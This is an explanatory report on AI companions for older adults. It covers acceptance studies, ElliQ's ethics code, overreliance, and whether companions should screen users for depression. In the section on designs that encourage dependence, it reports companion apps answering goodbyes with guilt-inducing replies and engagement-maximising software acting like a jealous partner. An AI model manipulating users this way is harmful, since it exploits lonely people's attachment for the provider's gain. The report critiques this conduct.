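A team at the Singapore University of Technology and Design studied what makes older people willing to use a chatbot. The team invited 140 people aged 60 to 89 living in the community to talk with Ami Chat, a chatbot it had built, and then surveyed them about using a chatbot in daily life. Ami Chat converses by voice in short, colloquial phrases, and its avatar is a cartoon Singaporean woman.

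Asia Research News' *Chatbot companions win over older adults by being genuine rather than ‘human’* reports that factors such as ease of use and health explained 26% of the variation in participants' willingness to use the chatbot. Three measures of the relationship explained a further 27%: how human-like the chatbot seemed, how authentic it seemed, and how much the exchange resembled talking to a friend. Participants who found the chatbot authentic or felt close to it were more willing to use it. Among participants who felt equally close to it, those who found it more human-like tended to be less willing to use it.

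Asian Scientist's *Older Adults Prefer AI Companions That Don’t Pretend To Be Human* (2026) omits that condition, which matters because human-like qualities may help people feel close to a chatbot, and this would indirectly raise their willingness. Every participant was also given the same chatbot, so the study compares people's impressions rather than designs. To find out whether a plainer avatar works better, a team would have to build two avatars and randomly assign people to them.

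The study took place in a single session, and people's intentions after a first meeting do not reliably predict what they will do in the third month. The team's earlier study, *Older Adults’ Attitude Towards and Intent to Use of AI-Powered Conversational Agents* (Sou, Lau and colleagues, 2025), has the same limitation, as its 32 participants used Ami Chat for about 20 minutes. It also found that the quality of the social interaction predicted willingness to use the agent.

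"Authentic" is ambiguous here. In the Singapore study it means that the chatbot seemed genuine and responsive, so a chatbot could score well by faking warmth skilfully. Berlinger and colleagues use it for a robot that is open about being a robot. A company that cites the Singapore result as proof of its honesty confuses the two meanings.

Participants who rated their health less positively were more willing to use the chatbot, mainly those who had trouble concentrating or were less satisfied with life. Both problems are common in depression. The most willing users may therefore include many people who need to be assessed for depression and who are less able to resist a design that exploits their need for company.

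Hyodol is about as far from a plain machine as a companion can get without claiming to be human. A Korean newspaper headline called it a seven-year-old grandchild. Sharkey and Sharkey cite critics of doll therapy in dementia care who say that it treats old age as a second childhood and encourages staff to do the same. Leineweber and colleagues found the same worry about toy-like and child-like robots. But a doll that acts like a child lets its owner be the grandparent, who feeds it, pats it and is in charge. This is more dignified than being repeatedly reminded about pills by a device that acts like a nurse. Turkle and colleagues also found that older people felt free to play with robots when researchers presented this as an adult activity.

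How people introduce the doll and talk about it therefore matters a great deal. A welfare worker who says "Here's your new baby" in a sing-song voice does more harm than the doll's round face. A sensible design would offer several appearances and roles, including an option with no family role, and let the person choose. Some people would find a simulated grandchild painful, particularly if they have lost a grandchild or never had one. The law in some places may also restrict simulated relatives.

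### Needs, memories and who speaks first

Hyodol's requests for pats and snacks make it appear to need its owner. Sparrow and Sparrow saw why designers would want this, since the inconvenient demands that friends and pets make are part of what makes those relationships absorbing. But companies also advertise robots as less trouble than a dog, and owners can switch them off. The robot becomes dull if its demands are easy to ignore and a burden if they are not.

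*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) describes how users of Replika, a companion app, have reported guilt and shame about deleting an account or leaving it idle. One user stopped talking to a companion for a day, troubled by what would happen to it if the user could no longer be there. An 85-year-old has more reason than most people to worry about this. Still, being needed can do people good, especially after a lifetime of looking after others. It seems harmless for a companion to ask for a pat when its owner is already in the room, but not to complain that she was out too long, because that penalises her for seeing other people.

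Memory has a similar trade-off. ElliQ's question about last week's stomach ache is more useful and more pleasant than a generic greeting, and the Singapore team recommends that chatbots remember past conversations. Knox and colleagues worry that near-perfect recall creates an imbalance, since people expect friends to forget things. If a companion's owner makes an unkind remark about her sister, she can't rely on it being forgotten. A companion could delete old conversations unless she asks it to keep them, and it should drop a subject when she asks. Memory also makes a companion harder to replace, which matters when a service ends.

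How often the companion starts a conversation affects how useful and how intrusive it is. A companion that only responds will do little for a person who is too low to start a conversation herself. One that starts too many may take up time when she might have called a friend. ElliQ scores whether she is likely to respond, but this solves only part of the problem, because a lonely person may respond every time. A fixed daily limit on the conversations the companion starts protects her even on days when she would welcome more.

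### ElliQ's code of ethics

Intuition Robotics has published a code of ethics for ElliQ that takes a position on most of these choices. The company's founder drafted the first version in 2016, before the product existed. Berlinger and colleagues reprint and analyse the code. Two of the paper's seven authors are the company's chief executive, Dor Skuler, and its product lead, Gili Ilan, and company staff wrote the documents it analyses. The paper interprets those documents and does not test the robot, so it is good evidence of the company's intentions but much weaker evidence of how ElliQ behaves in people's homes.

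Under the code, ElliQ must never pass itself off as human or try to deceive users about its nature. Berlinger and colleagues add that it reminds the user it is a robot, especially if it detects confusion. Its lamp-like body, which has no face, also helps make this clear. The rule covers the most obvious deception but still allows a human voice and an affectionate manner, and the paper itself calls the robot "she". Internal guidance about ElliQ's character determines whether it should say that it missed someone. The guidance lists things ElliQ should never say, even if a user asks, and a buyer could ask to see that list.

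The company also promises never to exploit the relationship to upsell products or services. This is valuable, because an older person may find it hard to refuse a companion she has grown attached to. But the company can still profit from her trust, since it keeps earning subscription fees if she is too attached to cancel. Health plans that pay for ElliQ want a return on their spending, so its encouragement to take medicines or see a doctor can serve the payer as well as the user. Under the code, her wishes should govern such unprompted suggestions "when possible", but the company decides when that is. A relative can propose goals, but they need her agreement. If she connects the robot to health professionals, however, they set some goals themselves, including medication instructions.

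Under its "Human Connection First" principle, the company commits to limiting ElliQ's daily overtures and creating opportunities for contact with other people. For example, the robot may suggest phoning a relative. The published principle gives no maximum number of overtures and does not limit conversations that the user starts. Creating contact is also harder when a user has no close relatives or friends left, and a suggestion to "call someone you love" could be cruel to her. To help her meet people, a companion would need information about local activities, such as a Tuesday lunch club, and whether anyone can drive her there.

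The code also covers manners, such as not discussing medicines while a guest is in the room. Skuler preferred a code to an "ethics police" that approves every feature. That may suit a small team, but the people who want a feature also judge whether the code allows it. Berlinger and colleagues note that government agencies reviewed ElliQ before hosting pilots, whereas products sold directly to consumers seldom face such a review. Agencies that buy in bulk can also write the promises into the contract, with a number for the daily limit and a right to inspect the record of overtures.

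### When attachment becomes overreliance

Bang's remark that she never gets hurt with Hyodol shows how strong an attachment can become. It could mean that the doll gives her a safe respite as she recovers from depression, or that she is giving up on people. If families do visit less, as her nurse feared, the attachment may grow because older adults have less human company.

Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, try to identify when attachment becomes a problem. They define emotional reliance as turning to an AI for emotional support, and do not treat it as harmful in itself. It becomes overreliance as it grows more intense, compulsive or exclusive, or reduces the person's autonomy. For example, a person might tell the companion about a quarrel, find that it helps, and come back after the next one. Later she might ask it whether she was in the right, trust its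 answer over her own judgement, and stop discussing quarrels with anyone else.

The researchers took 14 behaviours from earlier studies and looked for them in 114 conversations that 110 adults had donated from Replika and Character.AI, another companion app. Three to five people read each conversation. They found at least one of the behaviours in 63.2% of conversations but in only 9.8% of users' messages. Five conversations contained about 60% of those messages, so a few people relied on the AI far more than the rest. The readers saw signs of harm linked to the AI in 12 conversations, mostly negative feelings and dependency. The study cannot show that reliance caused the harm. The behaviours and harms often occurred together, but this is to be expected because the two lists overlap, with "emotional dependence" counted as a behaviour and "dependency" as a harm.

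The donors whose age was known averaged 33, and the list would be difficult to apply to people in their eighties. The most frequent behaviour was sharing one's private life, and the most widespread was treating the AI as a genuine companion. A widow who tells ElliQ about her late husband does both while using the product as intended. Nguyen and colleagues accept that no single behaviour proves a problem. For older users, the informative signs are probably changes in the rest of their lives, such as skipping the lunch club to stay in with the robot or not answering the phone.

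Software can detect some of these behaviours. The researchers tested three openly available language models, and at least one set-up performed well enough on 12 of the 14 behaviours. The software missed every case of the other two, which were saying that one no longer needs to talk to other people (five cases) and returning compulsively to the AI (one case). A daughter or a care worker would most want to know about these two behaviours, but there were few cases to test on.

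The good results also came from test sets in which one message in five showed the behaviour. Claims that the AI alone could meet the user's needs appeared in about one message in 800. Suppose a detector finds 90% of such claims, and nine in ten of the messages it flags on the test set are correct. In 8,000 ordinary messages, it would find 9 of the 10 claims and raise about 200 false alarms. There might be fewer false alarms, because the test deliberately included difficult cases, but most alarms would still be false.

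That is tolerable if the response is mild. Nguyen and colleagues propose matching the response to the behaviour. If someone keeps asking the AI to judge her relationships, it could ask what she thinks before answering, or offer several views. If she seems to be withdrawing from other people, it could encourage her to seek support elsewhere. They argue that more intrusive steps need stronger evidence, and that automated detection alone should never justify a drastic one. A mistaken warning can damage a relationship that was helping. Checking for overreliance also means analysing someone's most private conversations, so the company has to monitor her more closely to protect her.

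Encouraging people to seek support elsewhere can distress them if they have no access to it. One woman in the study became more distressed when her chatbot encouraged her to see a therapist, because she couldn't afford one. Another user was sad to be venting to an AI and felt there was nobody else. An older person with no visitors could react in the same way to advice to see more people. If they rely too much on an AI companion, the useful response is to arrange for someone to visit them.

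### Designs that encourage dependence

Knox and colleagues trace dependence partly to what companies choose to maximise. If a company rewards its software for longer or more frequent conversations, the software may learn to behave like a jealous partner. They cite an analysis of popular companion apps in which users who said goodbye commonly received replies that made them feel guilty or hinted that they would miss out on something. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that most of the links they draw between designs and harms are hypotheses for others to test. Still, designers can remove guilt-inducing replies without waiting for a trial, since it is hard to see what users would lose.

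Constant agreeableness is a harder case. Knox and colleagues worry that people who get used to a companion that never takes offence will have less patience with human friends. Bang's remark may describe this effect. But someone coming out of a bad marriage or a long depression may need some time without conflict, and it would be absurd for a companion to start arguments for the user's own good. Designers can make a companion warm without making it flatter the user. If a user says that her daughter never cares, the companion can respond kindly without agreeing.

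Knox and colleagues also list the lack of a natural ending as a harmful trait, since a subscription can continue indefinitely while human friendships fade or end. This seems less of a problem in late life, when the user has usually seen too many friendships end already, and they concede that the end of a human relationship causes great suffering too. But older people do recover, remarry or make friends in a new building, so a companion should be easy to use less and should not show a sad face when the user cuts back.

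### When the service ends

Many companions will be discontinued during their users' lifetimes. Knox and colleagues recall that owners of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, held mourning ceremonies in Japan after repair services stopped. More recently, some users mourned when OpenAI removed its GPT-4o model from ChatGPT's main interface. Nguyen and colleagues cite research in which users of the companion app Soulmate reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping when it closed.

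An update can have a similar effect even though the product keeps running. One woman in the study by Nguyen and colleagues complained that her companion no longer sent her messages, flowers and poems as it used to. An older person who notices such a change may not know that a company has replaced the software, and may wonder what they did wrong. Explaining the change beforehand in plain language, rather than in an email about version numbers, would spare them that worry.

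Older adults can also lose a companion provided by a public programme when a pilot runs out of money, when they lose eligibility or move into a home that doesn't allow the device, or when a trial finishes, as it did for the people in Japan who returned their robots after four weeks. If the companion checked on them, they lose that safety measure on the same day, and someone has to take over the check-in calls.

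Knox and colleagues suggest insurance to keep the servers running, or contracts that require a failing company to release its code. Large buyers might be able to negotiate that. A small council has cheaper options. It can tell people at the start how long the companion will be available, require several months' notice of a shutdown from the company, and let owners keep the doll or robot even if it no longer talks. It can also arrange a visit in the week the companion stops working, preferably from someone the person already knows.

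## Deciding whether the system should look for depression at all

A buyer who is satisfied with how a companion treats people still has to decide whether it should look for signs of depression. Sellers often bundle depression detection with companionship, but a companion doll can chat with its owner without analysing their voice. Buyers can choose from four levels of monitoring, which differ in how closely the software examines the person and who learns the result.

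| Level | What the companion does | What it adds | What it costs the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responding | Responds to what the person says about their mood and looks for nothing else | Help for people who speak up | Very little beyond the conversation itself |
| Asking | Asks about mood, with the person's permission | An opening for people who would not raise the subject | Questions they may not feel like answering |
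| Private scoring | Analyses speech or behaviour and tells only the user | A chance to catch a slow change that the person has not noticed | Assessment during conversations meant as company |
| Reporting | Passes a score or a concern to a relative, care worker or clinician | Somebody can act when the person does not | Less control over who knows and what they do about it |

CareCall belongs under reporting because it sends people's answers about sleep and meals to an office, even if it asks gently. ElliQ can work at both the asking and reporting levels, since it prompts users to complete the PHQ-2 and sends alerts to clinicians.

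### A widower at each level

Suppose an 81-year-old man lost his wife eight months ago and his council has given him a talking companion. In the past month he has complained several times of waking at four in the morning, and he has stopped mentioning the friends he plays cards with. He could be depressed or grieving, a new pill could be making him need the toilet at night, or the card game could have ended. *Large language models for late-life depression* (2026), a test of chatbots on depression in old age, notes that an infection or a medicine can cause a sudden change in mood or behaviour.

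If the companion only responds, it discusses only what he brings up. When he complains about waking at four, it expresses sympathy, asks what wakes him and perhaps suggests that he mention it to his doctor. It does not remark on the missing friends. If he says one morning that he can't see the point of getting up, it takes that seriously because he raised it. He keeps full control of the subject, but he may not bring it up for a year.

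A companion that asks about his mood would need his agreement beforehand, for example to one question every Sunday. This Sunday it asks how he has been feeling, because he has been sleeping badly. He might say he's fine and talk about the football, or he might explain that Frank, who hosted the card game, has gone into a nursing home, and that he hasn't felt like seeing the others since. Software that counted his words could not have detected that. The Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care's *Talking about mental health is important* (2025), a leaflet for patients, advises people to talk to a health care provider if they feel sad, sleep badly or no longer enjoy things. The companion could give him the same advice.

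With private scoring, the software tracks the user's complaints about sleep and how often he names a friend, and eventually tells only him that he seems lower than he did in the spring. This could help, since people can miss their own slow decline. But a private message helps only if he acts on it, and depression saps the energy and hope needed to make an appointment. He also learns that the companion has been tracking what he says, and he may start mentioning friends just to improve his score.

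Reporting doesn't rely on him to seek help. The system messages his daughter or a welfare officer, somebody visits, and the visit may lead to therapy or a change of tablets. It may also restart an argument about whether he can manage alone. His daughter receives a label such as "low mood" without the story about Frank, and he may stop talking about his nights.

Having the system ask this man about the signs, rather than only respond to him, brings much of the benefit with few drawbacks, because the signs are ambiguous and he can best explain them. Reporting would help most if he stopped answering altogether, and he could agree in advance to reporting in that situation.

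### The case for looking

Doctors often miss depression. *Recognition of depression by nurses in primary healthcare in Zimbabwe* cites a meta-analysis, mostly of studies in rich countries, in which primary care staff had recognised 47.3% of the people whom researchers found to be depressed. *Screening for Depression and Anxiety Using a Nonverbal Working Memory Task* reports that about half of cases in older people are undiagnosed. About 85% of older people with depression receive no help from Britain's National Health Service, according to *Can routine assessment of older people's mental health lead to improved outcomes*.

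Depression treatment works reasonably well once somebody arranges it. The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), an expert panel that grades preventive services, reviewed the evidence in *Depression and Suicide Risk in Adults* (2023) and found that psychotherapy reduced depression by 0.42 standard deviations among primary care patients. Psychotherapy also helped older adults, although there was little evidence on antidepressants in old age. The pooled trials of AI companions found an effect of only 0.07 for companionship. A companion that led even a few depressed people to therapy might therefore help them more than its conversation does.

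An AI companion also has many more chances to notice a problem than a doctor does. CareCall's short calls add up to more than two and a half hours a year with each person. A patient can look well for a yearly appointment, and seeing a doctor does not guarantee that anyone notices a problem. The USPSTF reports that 83% of Americans who die by suicide saw someone in primary care in their last year, but only 24% had a mental health diagnosis on record in the month before they died. Suicide rates among American men are highest after age 65.

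The missed cases may not be the ones that most need finding. *Case-finding for depression in primary care (CAIRO)* (2025) describes a World Health Organization study in 15 cities, in which patients whose depression went unrecognised had milder symptoms at the start and fared no worse afterwards. That weakens the case for looking for depression, but less so in older people, who often report bodily complaints. General practitioners recognise depression less readily from such complaints than when patients talk about their feelings or circumstances. Later studies also suggest that a significant minority of people who might benefit from treatment go undetected.

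### The case against looking

A bereaved man who wakes early, eats little and has lost interest in cards shows several signs of depression, but he may be grieving rather than depressed. If the system flagged him, he could easily end up in treatment. *Screening for depression in adults* (2026), an evidence review for the UK National Screening Committee, describes a study that screened more than 60,000 people. About 7% had raised symptoms or suicidal thoughts, and within eight weeks 70% of those had received an antidepressant, a referral or other follow-up. The review also cites research in which only 10 to 12% of people with milder symptoms later developed a more severe disorder, so early treatment would give many people a label and side effects for a problem that would not have got worse.

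Supporters of detection can reply that grief also hides depression. If everyone puts the widower's state down to mourning, he may go a year without help, and a warning only prompts somebody to look more closely. This is a good answer where a nurse or doctor has an hour to spend with him, but staff who are short of time may write a prescription because it is quicker than listening to him talk about his wife.

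People may also censor themselves. Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *PAIR*, tested a supportive chatbot that estimated users' emotions from their words. One participant felt that it took her emotions as "way too extreme", so she softened her wording. The 19 participants were aged 18 to 33, so they had little reason to fear that signs of low mood would lead to a move to a care home. An older person who does fear this has a stronger motive to hide their feelings, and those who hide them may include the people the system is meant to find.

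Patients hide things from doctors too, and some may find it easier to admit despair to a machine than to a person face to face. Even a few honest answers would tell us more than a relative learns from someone who always says she is fine. But a companion is not much company if she has to guard every sentence, whereas a relative's phone call is still valuable even if she fibs about her sleep. If the system asks about depression only at agreed times and sends the answers to no one, she can talk freely the rest of the time.

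Another objection is that monitoring intrudes on people at home, where they expect to be unobserved. According to an essay in The Conversation, older people may know that a device monitors them without realizing that it does so around the clock, and they may feel ashamed if it observes them crying, singing or dancing. Asking people how they feel is a small imposition by comparison, because they at least know when it is happening.

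Privacy also allows people to become very ill without anyone noticing, and adults are entitled to let an observer in, as many already do with a visiting nurse. This justifies offering detection to people who want it, but not building it into every device a council hands out, because a person who must agree to be scored for depression to get company has not chosen it freely. Software that scores all speech also monitors a person continuously, whereas a nurse announces each visit and leaves afterwards.

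Finally, detection can make age a reason for watching people. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From digital companionship to capability building*, object to treating older people as uniformly lonely or deficient, and point out that many use digital systems to find information, learn or solve everyday problems. Depression is not specific to old age either, and a council that chose whom to monitor by how common it is would start with young adults. The UK NSC review cites a survey from autumn 2022 in which 28% of people aged 16 to 29 in Great Britain reported more severe depressive symptoms, against 16% of all adults.

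Defenders of such schemes can point out that an 81-year-old who lives alone may have no one to notice a change in her behaviour, whereas a student's flatmates could notice that he had stopped leaving his room. This is a good reason to offer more attention to people who are isolated or recently bereaved, whatever their age. The UK NSC's *Criteria for a targeted screening programme* also require evidence that an agreed, identifiable level of risk can predict serious disease. A recent bereavement might meet that requirement, but reaching the age of 70 would not.

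### What older people accept

Research on home monitoring suggests that older people want it less than their families do. In a study of Meals on Wheels clients and their adult children, the children were keener on the technology than their parents. At an independent living complex that offered passive health monitoring, staff and the residents who had agreed to it disagreed about the boundaries of privacy. In other studies, older people wanted to control what an AI system tells their families and when they are monitored, but many existing systems allow little adjustment.

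Continued use is a poor measure of consent to monitoring. In a study of a remote health-monitoring system, the longer participants used it, the more they believed that people important to them wanted them to use it. Some may have kept using it to please their family. Much of this research also concerned movement, safety and physical health, and many people would probably be more protective of information about their moods.

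Willingness to have a companion is even weaker evidence of willingness to be scored. A buyer could explain the four levels to each person with no relative in the room, give them the companion whichever level they choose, and count the choices. If most people choose asking and hardly anyone chooses reporting, a contract built around reporting is the wrong one.

### Why national bodies disagree about screening

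National advisory bodies have disagreed for more than twenty years about whether doctors should screen all adults for depression. Their dispute applies to AI companions because software that scores every user for depression, including people who have never complained of low mood, is screening them.

The USPSTF recommends screening all adults for depression, including those over 65. It found 17 trials with 18,437 participants. Eight of them reported how many participants were depressed about six months later, and in these, screening programmes cut the odds of depression by 40%. If 20 in 100 people would otherwise have been depressed, about 13 would be with screening. However, the programmes did not significantly reduce the average severity of symptoms. Effects were smaller in older adults, and participants across the trials had little in common with the widower, since their average age was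 38 and 93% were women.

The Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care revisited the question in October 2025 and took the opposite position. *Depression in Adults (update)* firmly recommends against giving every adult a questionnaire with a cut-off score. The task force accepted only three trials, which studied American heart patients, British patients with osteoarthritis, and Chinese mothers two months after giving birth. The results either showed little or no difference between screened and unscreened people or were too uncertain to support a conclusion.

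The UK National Screening Committee also advises against screening. According to UK NSC (2026), its reasons in 2020 included the large number of people the test would wrongly identify as depressed and doubt about whether screening would reduce the harm done by depression. A later evidence review found so little new research that the committee proposed to stop reviewing the topic regularly. The public consultation on that proposal closed on 3 August 2026.

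Much of the disagreement is about which trials count. Most of the programmes in the American evidence added other help, such as a care manager who follows patients up, and only four of the 17 trials had an unscreened comparison group. A care manager might help depressed patients however the clinic found them. The Canadian reviewers wanted to know what screening itself adds. *Screening for depression among the general adult population and in women* explains that they excluded even a 1999 trial whose comparison group had answered one question about feeling depressed or sad over the past year, because they considered that question to be screening.

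Trials that try to isolate the effect of screening have found little or no benefit. *There are no randomized controlled trials that support the United States Preventive…* (2014) reports that a 2008 review of five such trials by Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence, found an average effect of −0.02 standard deviations. The American heart trial, which the UK NSC review describes in detail, assigned about 500 patients to each of three groups: screening, a notice to their doctor and treatment if needed; screening and a notice; and no screening. Over 18 months, the groups averaged 343, 351 and 339 days free of depression, respectively. These averages could hide a real benefit for a small number of patients, but the case for a screening programme depends on its effect across everyone it tests.

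The largest study in the UK review compared two groups of almost five million adults in Taiwan. One group had attended a check-up that included two questions about depression, and the other had not. The screened group started treatment for depression at a 63% higher rate, but their risk of admission to a psychiatric hospital was only 7% lower. Suicide rates did not differ overall, but among people over 65 they were higher in the screened group. Screening may not have caused this, because people who already feel unwell may be more likely to attend a check-up. Even so, the study does not support the hope that finding more depression will prevent suicides in old age.

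The three bodies also differ in how they treat costs and resources. The USPSTF leaves the cost of a service out of its assessment, whereas the Canadian panel worried that screening would divert scarce mental health care from people already known to need it. The Canadian panel was more certain of this harm than of any benefit from screening, which helps to explain how it could make a strong recommendation on evidence that it rated as very uncertain. The pattern goes beyond depression. *Consistency and sources of divergence in recommendations on screening with questionnaires* (2017) found that the Canadian and British bodies had made 11 recommendations against screening with questionnaires and none in favour, while the American panel had made four in favour.

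The American position could change, since the government has appointed eight new members to the panel. AcademyHealth's *The USPSTF Defended Its Purpose. The Fight Is Around It* (2026) reports that depression around pregnancy was on the agenda of their first meeting, in November 2026, and mentions no plan to reconsider the advice for adults in general.

The American evidence gives some support to a council that already employs someone to assess and follow up depressed people, but not to one that plans to buy detection without adding any care, which the trials did not test. All of the trials took place in clinics or maternal and child health services, so they give only indirect evidence about a doll used at home.

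### What detection would have to achieve

The UK NSC's *Criteria for a population screening programme* sets out 20 conditions covering the illness, the test, the treatment and the running of the programme. Late-life depression easily meets the first, which is that the condition should be an important health problem. The test must be validated, have a suitable cut-off for the people who will take it, and be acceptable to them. A questionnaire such as the GDS arguably meets the requirements for validation and cut-off, but a score derived from how often a man mentions his friends would still have to be shown to meet them.

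What happens after a positive result matters most. The criteria require an agreed policy on further investigation, enough staff before the programme starts, and evidence that early detection leaves people better off than usual care. A buyer can check this by tracing a hypothetical warning about the widower through local services. Someone has to read it, contact him within a set time, rule out his medication and other physical causes, and refer him to a service that will see him before the spring. If that service has a nine-month waiting list, he will be labelled as depressed but still waiting for treatment.

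The Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care estimates that the PHQ-9 would flag 22 of every 100 adults, 13 of whom would not be depressed. At that rate, a council with 2,000 users would have 440 people to assess after one round of screening. If each assessment took an hour, one full-time worker would need 11 weeks to finish them, not counting treatment. A companion that scores people every day could generate many more warnings.

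The criteria also call for high-quality randomised trials showing that the whole programme reduces illness or death. The study that estimated the monetary value of CareCall's suicide alerts did not include such a trial. A fair trial would give everyone the same companion, switch on detection for a random half, and compare how many people in each group were depressed a year later. It should also measure the harms of detection, including unnecessary prescriptions and any loss of trust in the companion.

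Until such a trial succeeds, buyers have little basis for making scoring or reporting a default. Asking people how they are needs less proof, as long as it stays close to ordinary conversation. The Canadian panel opposes questionnaires but wants clinicians to ask patients how they are and to stay alert for symptoms. A companion can ask in a similar way, though it should be able to direct anyone who says things are bad to useful help. Asking everyone the same question every week and acting when the answers cross a threshold would still be screening, even if the voice is friendly.

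### Whether a general-purpose assistant is different

Secretly scoring a man's requests to a general-purpose assistant for signs of depression would be harder to justify than scoring his conversations with a companion. When he asks for a soup recipe, he does not expect the assistant to assess his mood, and he has not agreed to it. The assistant's maker may not know that he is 81, widowed and alone, whereas a council that registered him for a companion knows this. The maker also has no welfare officer to send, so no care would follow.

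His expectations may change if he starts talking to the assistant every night about his wife. An assistant that remembers those conversations has much the same information as a companion, and its maker still has some responsibility even if it calls the assistant a productivity tool. That doesn't mean the assistant should score him for depression. It could offer to ask how he is doing from time to time, and accept a refusal.

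Ignoring an obvious sign of depression is a failure in either kind of product. A newsagent has no duty to check his customers for symptoms, but he should respond if one of them says he would rather be dead. An AI companion should do the same, and it does not need a screening score first. The advice against screening does not excuse ignoring such a remark. The recommendation in the Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care's *Depression in Adults (Update) (2025)* does not apply once a clinician suspects depression, and even the American recommendation in favour of screening covers only people without recognised signs.

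When signs of depression are less obvious, the system should intervene less. If the widower types that he keeps waking at four and that his wife died in the spring, a good answer would cover tablets and evening drinks, and mention that grief and depression can also wake people early. That gives him the information he needs to decide whether to see a doctor.

Providing a companion as part of someone's care brings an extra responsibility, because other people may take a lack of alerts as reassurance. If the council tells the widower's daughter that the device "keeps an eye on him", she may assume after a month without alerts that he is well, and phone less often. A council that chooses a companion which only responds should tell both father and daughter plainly that nobody is checking his mood.

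## Choosing a detection method and counting its errors

A council that has decided, with its users' agreement, to look for depression then has to choose a detection method. The companion can ask the questions on a standard questionnaire, or software can infer mood from speech, words or behaviour without asking about it, which is called passive detection. Every method misses some depressed people and flags some who aren't depressed, and a council can seldom tell from the percentage in a seller's brochure how many of each to expect.

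### How the methods work

A spoken questionnaire is the easiest method to understand. The companion reads out the PHQ-9 or the GDS, scores each answer and adds up the scores. The GDS suits the telephone because its answers are yes or no. On the PHQ-9, the software has to classify an answer like "on and off" as either several days, which scores 1, or more than half the days, which scores 2. Staff can see which answers produced the total, and the person knows when the assessment is happening. The drawback is that the questions take time. *Digital Phenotyping for Detecting Depression Severity in a Large Payor-Provider System* (Karlin, Henry and colleagues, 2025) found that the PHQ-9 took up nearly a fifth of the time in calls between an American health insurer's case managers and its members.

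Acoustic analysis measures how people sound rather than what they say. Software divides a recording into short slices and measures how fast the person speaks, how long and how regular the pauses are, and how loud the voice is. It also measures voice quality, including how breathy the voice is and how much its pitch and loudness vary from one vibration of the vocal cords to the next. A statistical model trained on recordings of people with and without depression then combines the measurements into a score. The method works even if the person talks only about football, but a care worker can't tell from the score whether the person's mood, dentures or a poor phone connection produced it.

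Word analysis starts from a transcript. *A transparent four-feature speech model for depression screening* (Mekulu, Aqlan and Yang, 2026) describes a small model that uses four measures. It counts words from a list that includes "hopeless" and "useless", rates how negative the whole text is, and measures the distance between grammatically linked words to gauge sentence complexity. Simpler sentences raise the model's score. For the fourth measure, a language model converts the transcript into a list of numbers representing its meaning, which the researchers reduced to the one number that best predicted depression.

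A word list can't distinguish "I feel useless" from "the buses are useless". A language model takes context into account, but it is harder to explain. Mekulu and colleagues looked at the transcripts that scored highest on their fourth measure. In one, the speaker mentioned racism and police brutality, and in another, the speaker was nervous and didn't know what to do next. They suggest that the measure captures psychological weight. The measure might also raise the scores of people who discuss the news or are puzzled by a machine, as many 85-year-olds with a new device will be.

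Activity and sleep sensors require no conversation. A district of Seoul uses "smart plugs" that track electricity use and light and alert welfare staff when nothing changes, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Conversation with Artificial Intelligence... Yeongdeungpo-gu Operates 'Smart AI Check-in Service'*. More elaborate systems learn a person's routine and flag departures from it. If a woman normally boils the kettle by eight and one morning doesn't, she may have fallen, overslept or gone to stay with her sister. Such sensors are well suited to detecting emergencies, but depression usually develops over weeks, and software that keeps updating its baseline can end up treating a slow decline as normal.

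A microphone can also work as an activity sensor. *Speech analysis for detecting depression in older adults* (Martínez-Nicolás, Criado and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which 29 older people with depression and 29 without it wore a device that picked out their own speech over a day. The depressed people spoke much less, which the researchers took as a sign of less social contact. For someone who lives alone, though, a quiet day may be normal. The device would also have to listen all day, which is a large intrusion just to measure how much someone talks.

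### Why old age changes the same signals

Healthy ageing alters the lungs, the vocal tract and the muscles used in speech. Voices become hoarser, rougher and breathier, and people speak more slowly and pause more often. Software trained on younger adults can therefore misclassify healthy older speakers as depressed. One study in the review by Martínez-Nicolás and colleagues divided 152 adults into four age bands and classified them more accurately when it took age into account. Measures of voice quality worked best for the older adults, while other measures mattered more for the younger ones.

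Medication can have a similar effect. Another study in the review compared nine older people with depression and ten without it. Only slower speech clearly separated the groups, while the length of pauses and the range of vowel sounds seemed to depend on sex, medication or cognitive state. If the depressed volunteers in a training set take antidepressants or sleeping tablets and the healthy ones don't, software may learn to recognise the effects of the tablets. It would then do worst with untreated people, whom a council most wants to find.

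Cognitive impairment is even harder to distinguish from depression. The review *AI-Based Measurement Tools for Intrinsic Capacity in Older Adults* associates impairment with slow speech, frequent pauses and poorer grammar, and depression with low energy, a monotonous voice, brief answers and a negative tone. But slow speech and long pauses are also among the most consistent signs of depression in the studies that Martínez-Nicolás and colleagues collected. Apathy, a loss of motivation common in dementia, also makes the two conditions harder to tell apart. In a study of 40 people, changes in the voice were more closely related to apathy than to cognitive state.

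The most direct test used picture descriptions by people with Alzheimer's disease, half of them by people who also had depression. Software classified 66% of the descriptions correctly, compared with 50% expected by chance. Analysing the words has the same problem, because cognitive decline affects them too. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Health Research and Care* describes a test in which GPT-4 read transcripts from 52 people and correctly identified 77% of those with mild cognitive impairment and 83% of those without it. A program that flags short, simple answers as signs of low mood may be detecting early dementia instead, which calls for a different conversation and referral.

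Questionnaires have this problem as well. Alexopoulos, Bountoulis and colleagues (2025), in *The potential of depressive symptoms to identify cognitive impairment in ageing*, compared GDS answers from 2,213 older people in Greece. Scores indicated moderate to severe depression in about 3% of people without cognitive impairment, 6% of those with mild impairment and 14% of those with Alzheimer's dementia. Some of the increase is probably real, since depression often accompanies dementia, but some comes from the questions, one of which asks about memory problems. A person may also lack the insight into their own state to answer accurately.

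### What the accuracy figures are worth

A test's sensitivity is the share of people with depression whom it flags, and its specificity is the share of people without depression whom it leaves unflagged. Sellers often quote accuracy, the share of all people classified correctly, which can mislead when few people are depressed. If 15% of a council's users have depression, a program that classifies everyone as healthy is 85% accurate but detects none of the people with depression.

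Martínez-Nicolás and colleagues reviewed 16 studies of people over 55, of which 11 built software to detect depression. They report accuracies of 76 to 95%. The best result for depression, about 96% in men, came from software that analysed facial expressions as well as speech, which can't be done over an ordinary telephone call. The study that produced this result is also one of three papers about the same 319 people with cognitive impairment, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between studies of different people would be.

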